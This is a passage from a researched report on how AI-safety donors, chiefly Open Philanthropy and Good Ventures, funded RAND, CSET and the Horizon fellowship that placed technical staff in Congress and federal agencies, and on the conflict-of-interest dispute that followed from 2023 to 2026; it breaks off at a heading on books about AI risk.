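The first large AI gift to RAND was $5.5 million in April. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, a grant page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Matheny could spend it at his discretion and chose a technology policy training programme and a research fund. The second was $10.5 million in October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that Matheny divided it among several projects, including RAND's graduate school and a research centre on China,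 so even this money did not all go to AI risk.

RAND received a gift for biosecurity between the two. Politico dates it to May and puts it at $10 million, but Good Ventures lists what appears to be the same gift at $14 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which collects data from tax filings, shows a payment of $10 million in 2023. RAND may have received the remaining $4 million later. The three large gifts to RAND in 2023 totaled $26 million or $30 million, depending on the figure used, of which $16 million was for AI and other emerging technology.

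Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, also put the AI gifts at $16 million in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter is a partisan attack on the executive order and wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its figure for the gifts is correct.

RAND staff helped draft parts of the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October. The October gift came too late to pay for much of that work. The April gift could have helped, but it came five months after ChatGPT's release. A RAND scientist was also circulating a proposal for licensing AI by 19 April, so he had probably begun it without the April money.

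RAND is therefore poor evidence that earlier grants to an institution prepared it for 2023. If earlier funding did help prepare RAND, it did so through Matheny, who had led CSET with Open Philanthropy's money and then worked on technology policy in the White House. But he had been a senior intelligence official before he led CSET, and might well have ended up at RAND without Open Philanthropy.

### What was ready when ChatGPT appeared

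The table sets out what each institute had produced by the end of 2022 and what use its work or staff had in 2023.

| Institute | Start | AI safety funding | Product by the end of 2022 | Known use in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 2017 | Open Philanthropy, later also Tallinn's fund | Research on AI governance | July paper on regulating frontier models |
| CSET | 2019 | About $102 million from Open Philanthropy | More than 120 reports on AI and security | Director's Senate testimony |
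| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | By 2021 | Philanthropic donors | *Future Proof* | Not established |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 | Technical research | Extinction statement |
| Epoch | 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Data on trends in AI | Citations by the British government, year unclear |
| CNAS | 2007 | Open Philanthropy grants for Danzig and Scharre | *Technology Roulette* | Scharre's support for licensing |
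| RAND | 1940s | A grant in 2020, large gifts from April 2023 | Some studies of AI and security | Senate testimony, help with the executive order |

By the end of 2022 the field had researchers who could explain AI to officials and two think tanks in Washington where some of them worked, but far fewer finished proposals. The uses in the last column mostly depended on people, and several of the important documents date from 2023. This fits Muehlhauser's decision to fund people before he knew which policies he wanted.

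Open Philanthropy's own spending followed the same pattern. In April 2023 it gave $6.9 million to Epoch, $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and the $5.5 million to RAND, a total of $16.4 million. Grants take time to arrange, so it may have started on some of these before ChatGPT was released. But a field that had finished preparing would not have needed so much new money once the public was paying attention.

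Advocacy was the largest gap. PauseAI, which organises protests against the development of more powerful AI, started in 2023. So did the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, and the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls. The field had avoided advocacy for years, partly from the same fear of premature regulation and bad publicity that donors and researchers had expressed in 2017 and 2019. In policy, donors had mostly paid for advisers of the kind Bordelon described. Before 2023, hardly any organisation existed mainly to campaign for a particular AI safety law.

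Campos and Schiff nevertheless conclude that by the end of the 2010s the field "was ready for the mainstream", meaning that it had money, supporters among respected academics and close ties to the leading AI companies. The record supports them on those points. But they also write that the field had concentrated on technical research and shifted much of its attention to policy only after ChatGPT, when a small number of experts faced a surge of demands.

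## Fellowships that placed technical staff in the US government

Donors also paid for people to work inside the US government and at think tanks close to it. The best-known programme began at Open Philanthropy in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. In spring 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared, Horizon had at most three AI fellows in government. Lazzaro noted that by October more than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in Washington.

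### Why offices take staff they do not pay

Congress and federal agencies struggle to hire people who understand AI. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Federal hiring is slow and hard to navigate, and companies pay far more. Even Ted Cruz, who objected in 2024 to agencies using outside staff for AI policy, has said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

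A fellow paid by an outside organisation solves part of this problem at almost no cost to the office. Open Philanthropy cited demand for such fellows when it invited its first applicants in 2021. In 2019, 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In 2020, each fellow chosen by TechCongress, a programme for technologists, received seven offers. Because many offices wanted a fellow but could not get one, a new programme probably added to the government's technical staff and took few places from existing programmes.

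Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, helped recruit CSET's first staff in 2019. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and CSET often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He looked for programmes that would train the technical applicants in policy and found very few.

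### How a placement works

Open Philanthropy asked its first applicants to submit a CV, two essays and a short statement of motivation by 15 September 2021. It wanted people who were interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society, or who had relevant expertise, and it expected most of them to be new to policy. It planned to choose finalists in November and December.

Finalists bound for think tanks and federal agencies then trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, mostly online, and finished with a weekend in Washington. They learned how the relevant institutions work, how to write for officials and which offices might suit them. Finalists bound for Congress instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation.

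Finalists then had to find a host. Open Philanthropy introduced them to hiring managers, commented on their applications and coached them for interviews, but the host decided whom to take. Finalists for think tanks and agencies had two months to get an offer, and anyone without one left the programme. Placements lasted six months for junior fellows and a year for the rest, and could be renewed once. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner.

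Horizon has kept the same sequence. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for applicants, states that Horizon provides the salary and benefits and the host supervises and directs all the work. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies.

If the programme works as described, the sponsor has little control over a fellow's daily work but much more over who becomes a fellow. Offices choose from people the programme has already selected and trained, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy selected partly for interest in its own priorities. This selection could change which concerns an office hears about, even if nobody instructs the fellows.

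### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Fellows and other outside staff can enter federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act lets an employee of a university or nonprofit work for the government temporarily without giving up their job. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Congress originally intended the Act to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal experts. But within about five years, federal agencies were using it to fill their own posts.

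Such assignments are now common. In 2022, people on them filled almost one in eight full-time-equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation. Under Biden, they included the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the National AI Director. The Act therefore covers both junior researchers and people with considerable authority, even though neither group goes through competitive hiring or the usual process for political appointments.

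A congressional fellowship works differently, as the table shows.

| | Assignment under the Act | Congressional fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A federal agency, including White House offices | A member's office or a committee |
| Outside job | The assignee keeps it and can return to it | The fellow does not need one |
| Pay | The home institution often pays, and the agency may reimburse it | The sponsor pays |
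| Salary level | Can match the outside salary, even if that is far above government pay | Set by the sponsor |
| Position | A federal employee for most purposes, including ethics laws | A temporary member of the office's staff, under its direction |

Press accounts sometimes confuse assignments under the Act with congressional fellowships. The Washington Examiner wrote in 2025 that the Act allows nonprofits to pay fellows in Congress, but Cui and colleagues describe it as a route into federal agencies. The difference affects who pays. An agency can use public money to reimburse the home institution for an assignee's salary, whereas a congressional fellow's sponsor pays the salary and donates the fellow's labour.

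### Older programmes and other donors

Fellowships had placed outsiders on congressional staff for decades before AI safety donors adopted the practice. The American Political Science Association has run a congressional fellowship since 1953 for political scientists, journalists and others. AAAS places scientists in Congress and in federal agencies. One of Open Philanthropy's first fellows, Joseph Keller, had already been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation.

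TechCongress applied the model to people from the technology industry and related research. It lists past fellows with Democrats such as Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons, and with Republican staff on committees in both chambers. *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) reported that TechCongress expected to reach its goal of placing 24 technologists in Congress that year. One of the June fellows joined a House science subcommittee to work on subjects including AI research and standards. By comparison, two fellows from Open Philanthropy's first class had gone to Congress.

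TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces its sixteenth cohort, with 15 fellows for 2026 whose subjects include AI. Tax data in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, so some of the money for AI safety now supports the older programmes too.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also paid for staff in the White House. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) drew on Politico's reporting to describe how Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became chief of staff. The initiative had similar arrangements for several of his colleagues. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

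Politico returned to the subject in December 2022 and reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the administration. The next month, Senator Chuck Grassley began reviewing how agencies used the 1970 Act. The argument about outside-funded AI staff had begun before most people had heard of Horizon.

Schmidt's priorities differed from those of the AI safety community. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Congress to spend heavily on AI research to compete with China. Counting all the outside-funded AI staff in Washington in 2023 as part of the AI safety community would therefore overstate its presence there.

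### From Open Philanthropy's fellowship to Horizon

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $2,869,940 for its first class of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow (Open Philanthropy 2022). The money went to the fellows and some of their hosts, and covered the programme's other costs.

The $2.9 million that the Washington Examiner called Horizon's seed funding paid for a fellowship inside Open Philanthropy, before Horizon was a separate organisation. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit and no experience of running one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to host a trial, which he says he ran independently. After one cycle, Open Philanthropy gave further grants to launch Horizon.

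Horizon then raised much more. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million in 2023, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $17.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money for other donors. The tax filings do not name those donors, so the couple's share could be well above the 39% that Good Ventures gave. Horizon has other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but most of those named in the filings gave small amounts.

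Horizon had ample money for a programme of its size. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, when most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay below what companies offer partly to select people who would later accept a government salary. Pay has since risen. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces the call for the 2027 class, lists $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow. Horizon has also added a faster route into executive agencies for people who already have policy experience.

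Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026, according to a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Without the original 15, that leaves at least 65 for the classes of 2023 to 2025, or about 22 a year. Horizon was preparing 35 more for 2026, its largest class. Higher totals usually include other programmes. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 150 fellows, but that figure comes from a review that counted everyone any Horizon programme had helped enter technology policy.

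By the autumn of 2025, nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. The programme therefore appears to be bipartisan. There had been dozens of fellows in all, which suggests that only a minority went to Congress. Others went to the Defense and Commerce Departments, the White House and think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

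Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows have gone into full-time jobs in policy or government. An earlier call for applicants gave the figure as 100%, but that counted people who went to graduate school. Both figures are high, but they don't measure how many fellows would have had the same careers without Horizon. Keller had managed federal relations for the American Psychological Association before his fellowship, and Krystal Jackson, another of the first fellows, had already worked at CSET, which hosted her again for the fellowship.

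Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Although Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, it judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers. The interviews are better evidence than the retention rate because they at least address what the fellowship changed.

### Who was in government in spring 2023

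The 2022 class had 15 fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow, so readers can work out who could have advised officials on AI from inside government when attention rose.

There were three:

- Max Katz, a physicist who had worked for the chip company NVIDIA, was with Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and supported the Senate AI Caucus.
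- Julia Pan, who had supported technology start-ups and researched AI ethics at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was with the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science.
- Lisa Einstein, who had studied computer science and international policy at Stanford, was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The three AI fellows in government began in 2022 on renewable one-year terms, so they were probably still there in the spring of 2023. The other seven AI fellows were at think tanks such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Three of those seven were junior fellows with initial terms of six months and might have left by then.

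Not all ten fellows can be treated as advocates for the AI safety community, either. Michael Yang, who had studied algorithmic fairness, went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in government technology. Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. According to the biographies, only Di Cooke and Hadrien Pouget had held posts at institutes concerned mainly with long-term or catastrophic risks from AI, and both went to think tanks. A short biography is a poor guide to someone's beliefs, but these backgrounds suggest that Open Philanthropy did not recruit only people who already worked on extinction risk.

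Horizon's next class of fellows started work in the summer of 2023, according to a Horizon notice that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted. They therefore could not have helped cause the public alarm and surge of interest in March and May. They were in place for the Senate's forums in September and for at least the last weeks of work on the executive order.

The earlier preparation still affected when these fellows arrived. If Horizon followed its predecessor's calendar, it chose them around the end of 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, and trained them early in 2023. Open Philanthropy's first class had started work five to ten months after the application deadline. A donor who had the idea only after ChatGPT's release would also have had to design a programme and find applicants, and would have struggled to place anyone before the executive order. Having an existing programme probably put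 fellows in place several months sooner, in a year when most of the important events happened within several months.

### Matheny and Buchanan in the White House

CSET's senior staff entered government by another route. Jason Matheny, its founding director, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with the administration's AI policy.

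The details became public in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, based on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

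The arrangement drew accusations of a conflict of interest because CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy's money. But the government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, so taxpayers covered it. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the institution he came from, and Matheny had chosen him for the government position.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship and broken no law or ethics rule. He said he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and added that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean that CSET or its donors dictated what the two men thought or did, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

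Buchanan's case is still better evidence of influence than the fellows' placements. He had a recognised part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, whereas no comparable policy is on record for Katz, Pan or Einstein. He and Matheny had also both worked at CSET, which made it easy for Matheny to judge whether Buchanan would be useful in the White House.

The effect of Open Philanthropy's funding is less clear, because neither man was a newcomer trained by a donor. Biden's staff might well have hired both even if CSET had never existed, though perhaps not together. Matheny left the White House five months before ChatGPT appeared, so he influenced the events of 2023 mainly through the people he had recruited and through RAND.

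## The reporting on Open Philanthropy's funded staff and the dispute over it

The fellowships became a public controversy on 13 October 2023, two and a half weeks before Biden signed the executive order, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon established that Horizon fellows worked for several of the people writing AI legislation, but he did not identify a bill that a fellow had changed. Critics have cited the article ever since, sometimes to support claims that go beyond his findings.

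### What Politico found

Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's chief lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal, who had just proposed the licensing framework with Hawley, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for two congressional committees and for the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Bordelon asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

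| Host | Fellow's subject | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich, Democrat | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Senator Rounds, Republican | AI | No reply |
| Senator Young, Republican | Biosecurity | The fellow has little to do with AI and mostly supports Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
| Senator Blumenthal, Democrat | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan |
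| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and now has a permanent job there |

Bordelon drew on interviews and documents, many of them public. Horizon's website listed the fellows and their hosts. Photographs from inside the Senate's closed forum in September showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. Their presence suggests the offices trusted them with the subject, though the photographs don't show what advice they gave.

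Bordelon also wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". His main support was an Open Philanthropy web page, which said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and in educating members of Congress. The page described the fellows' job, but Bordelon named no provision that a fellow had drafted. Lazzaro's summary of the article for Fortune dropped the "appear" and described the fellows as "directly influencing AI policy".

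Still, at least one Horizon fellow has probably drafted something, because fellows from other programmes do. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes a TechCongress fellow in the House Speaker's office who helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Another helped a Senate committee prepare proposals for renewing a small-business research programme. It is much harder to tell whether a senator would have wanted something different without the fellow. The offices' answers do not settle this, since a senator's office is unlikely to admit that an outsider was setting its policy.

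The article's clearest example of someone trying to move Congress towards a particular policy was Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who circulated a licensing proposal. Alstott, who was not a Horizon fellow, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. After he and others testified in September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests they reinforced a fear he already had.

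### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a specific policy interest, or draft legislation that could benefit those funders. He objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

Politico's October article described several ties between Open Philanthropy and the AI industry. In 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

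Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that its staff, funders or grantees were after money. He said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic the most and so help smaller competitors. Critics replied that only large companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime.

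The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". If the fellows were there to serve the companies, it is unclear which company's policy they were supposed to promote.

But Levine's answers concern money, and Stretton also objected on policy grounds. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risk seriously, whether or not anyone profited. Zwetsloot's reply is more relevant to this objection, because he denied that the fellowship served particular policy goals and said that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. If so, Horizon gave up an obvious means of control, though a funder can benefit from having sympathetic people in Congress without choosing which offices they work in.

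Stretton's rule would also exclude many fellowships unrelated to AI. TechCongress is modelled on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill, and a health foundation presumably has views on health policy. Congress could reasonably adopt such a rule, but it would then have to pay to replace the lost expertise.

Under his promise, Moskovitz won't personally profit from Anthropic, but his philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic becomes more valuable. This problem has grown since 2023. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depends on two stock market listings. Even donors who sincerely want strict regulation of AI companies will have less to give away if it lowers those companies' value.

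### Disclosure and selection by belief

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only looked independent. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a co-author of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said it was "all kind of hidden".

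Levine answered that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the programme.

Anyone could look up the programme's fellows and hosts, so "hidden" is too strong a word for it. Open Philanthropy had also published the names of the first class and the size of the grant. But Levine would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since then, saying the number was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. A voter could find out who was advising a senator but not how much the adviser's sponsor depended on one donor, so Skaggs's request for full disclosure was reasonable even if nobody had meant to conceal anything.

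Horizon and Open Philanthropy also said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks from AI. Bordelon's October article quotes a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It described the fellowship as open to people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page when Bordelon wrote.

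The document makes the denial less reassuring, though it does not prove that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs. Applicants could see what the funder cared about, and those who shared its concerns had more reason to apply. A programme can end up with like-minded fellows this way without rejecting anyone for their views.

The fellows' views seem to have varied. Someone close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that some were sceptical of effective altruism, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. The source was anonymous and probably friendly, but readers can check the essays. The essays and the first class's mixed backgrounds suggest that the programme favoured an interest in catastrophic risk without requiring it.

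### Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had attended the Senate's September forum. She feared that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". Venkatasubramanian said Congress might not deal with both sets of concerns because it has so little time for technology that "we get one shot" before it stops paying attention.

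An AI and biosecurity researcher made a related complaint in another Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. The researcher, who stayed anonymous for fear of losing funding, thought policymakers in Washington were turning their attention to extinction risk only because they kept hearing about it, and hadn't asked whether the risk was real.

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Levine added that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

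Later events suggest that Congress had more than one chance. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes two bills under discussion in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a draft of almost 270 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would govern frontier models. The GUARD Act would require chatbots to verify users' ages, which is a present-day concern. State legislators had also introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year.

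Lawmakers also became less concerned about catastrophe. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. By the following year, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. The article credits a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta and others with getting key lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

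The Senate's forums produced no meaningful legislation in 2024 on either extinction risk or present harms, and the executive order addressed both. So it is hard to find a protection against present harms that the focus on extinction displaced. Still, staff who work on extinction have less time for problems like biased hiring software, and nobody appears to have measured how much time Congress lost this way.

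In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance had far less money and organisation than Open Philanthropy's network. She was probably right that donors had given catastrophic harms many more advocates in Washington than present ones. The evidence that this stopped Congress from regulating present harms is much weaker, because Congress did not regulate catastrophic ones either.

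### Fellows funded by technology companies

Less than two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on a second group of outside-funded staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individual donors supplied the rest.

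The fellows worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee. There were twice as many of them as Horizon AI fellows in the senators' offices that Bordelon had named in October, and Heinrich and Rounds each had one fellow from both groups. AI companies were also using the practice that Open Philanthropy's critics had described.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the association's head, Sudip Parikh, that its next class of fellows would otherwise arrive too late to advise Congress on AI. Mundie then asked friends at the companies for money. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and the association said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked.

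Horizon and Open Philanthropy had given much the same defence. Stretton rejected it in both cases and asked how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The companies' commercial stake was more direct than Open Philanthropy's, because Congress was considering rules for their products.

The programme's speed also matters to the preparation claim. Wagstaff (2026), who advised Kelly on AI, interviewed on 15 August, received a job offer on the 18th and flew to Washington on the 30th. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a law firm's notice from 5 September, lists all six as already working in the Senate, though Bordelon dates their placement to October. Horizon's second class had started only that summer. An organisation with no plans for AI fellows before July was therefore at most a few months behind one that had prepared since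 2021.

The association could move this fast because it had run science fellowships for 50 years. Its example suggests that an established fellowship programme mattered more than early work on AI safety. But the two efforts overlapped somewhat. Horizon contributed $150,000 in what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds", and one of the six fellows, Eoghan Stafford, had come from GovAI.

Other arrangements were more openly commercial. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, said this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

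TechCongress started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations. Its founder, Travis Moore, considered it a "red flag" if an applicant wanted to work only on AI. That policy makes it harder for a donor to use fellows to promote one issue, and it distinguishes TechCongress from both Horizon and the science association's AI programme.

### Senator Cruz's letters

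Ted Cruz opened a formal inquiry based on the reporting. In July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department to ask who had carried out Biden's order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The White House had announced in April that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days, after hiring only 150 people for AI roles.

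Cruz suspected that agencies had used outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In his letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he acknowledged that they could instead have paused other projects or given existing employees more work. As evidence of improper influence, he cited Bordelon's October article and a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. He concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside to suppress competition, but he gave no example of a company directing a fellow's work.

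In the letter, Cruz also attacked Eric Schmidt, on different grounds. He complained that Schmidt had paid for associates at a White House office with an "aggressive agenda" on algorithmic discrimination, one of the present harms that Raji feared Washington would neglect. Raji's side and Cruz's both objected to donors paying for government staff, but they disagreed about which policies the donors were promoting.

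Cruz had stronger evidence for his point about transparency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2022 that the government's personnel office lacked complete data on these assignments. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the personnel office did not know how often agencies used them. Neither Cruz nor his opponents could look up how many AI staff had entered agencies this way.

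He then extended his inquiry from fellows to institutions. In September 2024 he questioned RAND about the executive order, and in November he asked the Justice Department whether GovAI had registered as a foreign agent. FedScoop reported that his letter cited a conference that GovAI, which is based in Britain, planned to hold in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

### Export controls in 2025

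In November 2025, the Washington Examiner shifted attention to restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Some of the evidence came from Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". Another, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue working in government.

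This is better evidence than Politico had in 2023 because it describes what particular fellows worked on, but it does not show that they changed their hosts' minds. As the Washington Examiner noted, national security hawks also support export controls, so a committee or bureau could have assigned this work for its own reasons.

The Examiner also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act. Blumenthal's office had declined to answer a similar question two years earlier. Reporters still had no evidence connecting the fellow to the bill beyond their presence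 in the same office.

### The argument in 2026

By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The administration complains that the network's ideas would hold AI companies back, whereas critics in 2023 had accused the network of helping those companies.

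The older accusation is also still made, mainly against Anthropic. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms.

Companies have other ways to reach congressional staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) described how an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. Horizon's total income from 2022 to 2024 was about $30 million. Fellows have the advantage of working in congressional offices every day, but companies can easily outspend the programmes that pay for fellows.

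Supporters and critics of the fellowships largely agree that Congress should employ more experts itself. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which then cost $22 million a year. Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Zwetsloot told Politico in 2023 that he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, considers the fellowships broadly positive, but asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

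Congress has barely begun to hire its own AI specialists. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced he would recruit an AI fellow for his own staff. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up*, found no other House member who had directly hired someone to work only on AI. If in-house specialists were still this rare in 2026, fellows in 2023 probably had little competition inside their offices, which makes it more plausible that their advice mattered.

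## Books, surveys and explainers available before ChatGPT

Books were available to any journalist or official, while fellows could advise only the offices they worked in. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, four well-known books already explained how advanced AI might end in catastrophe, and shorter introductions did too. Direct borrowings from the four books are surprisingly hard to find in the articles and hearings of 2023. References to an August 2022 survey of AI researchers are much easier to find, though some prominent writers misreported it.

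### Four books on the danger

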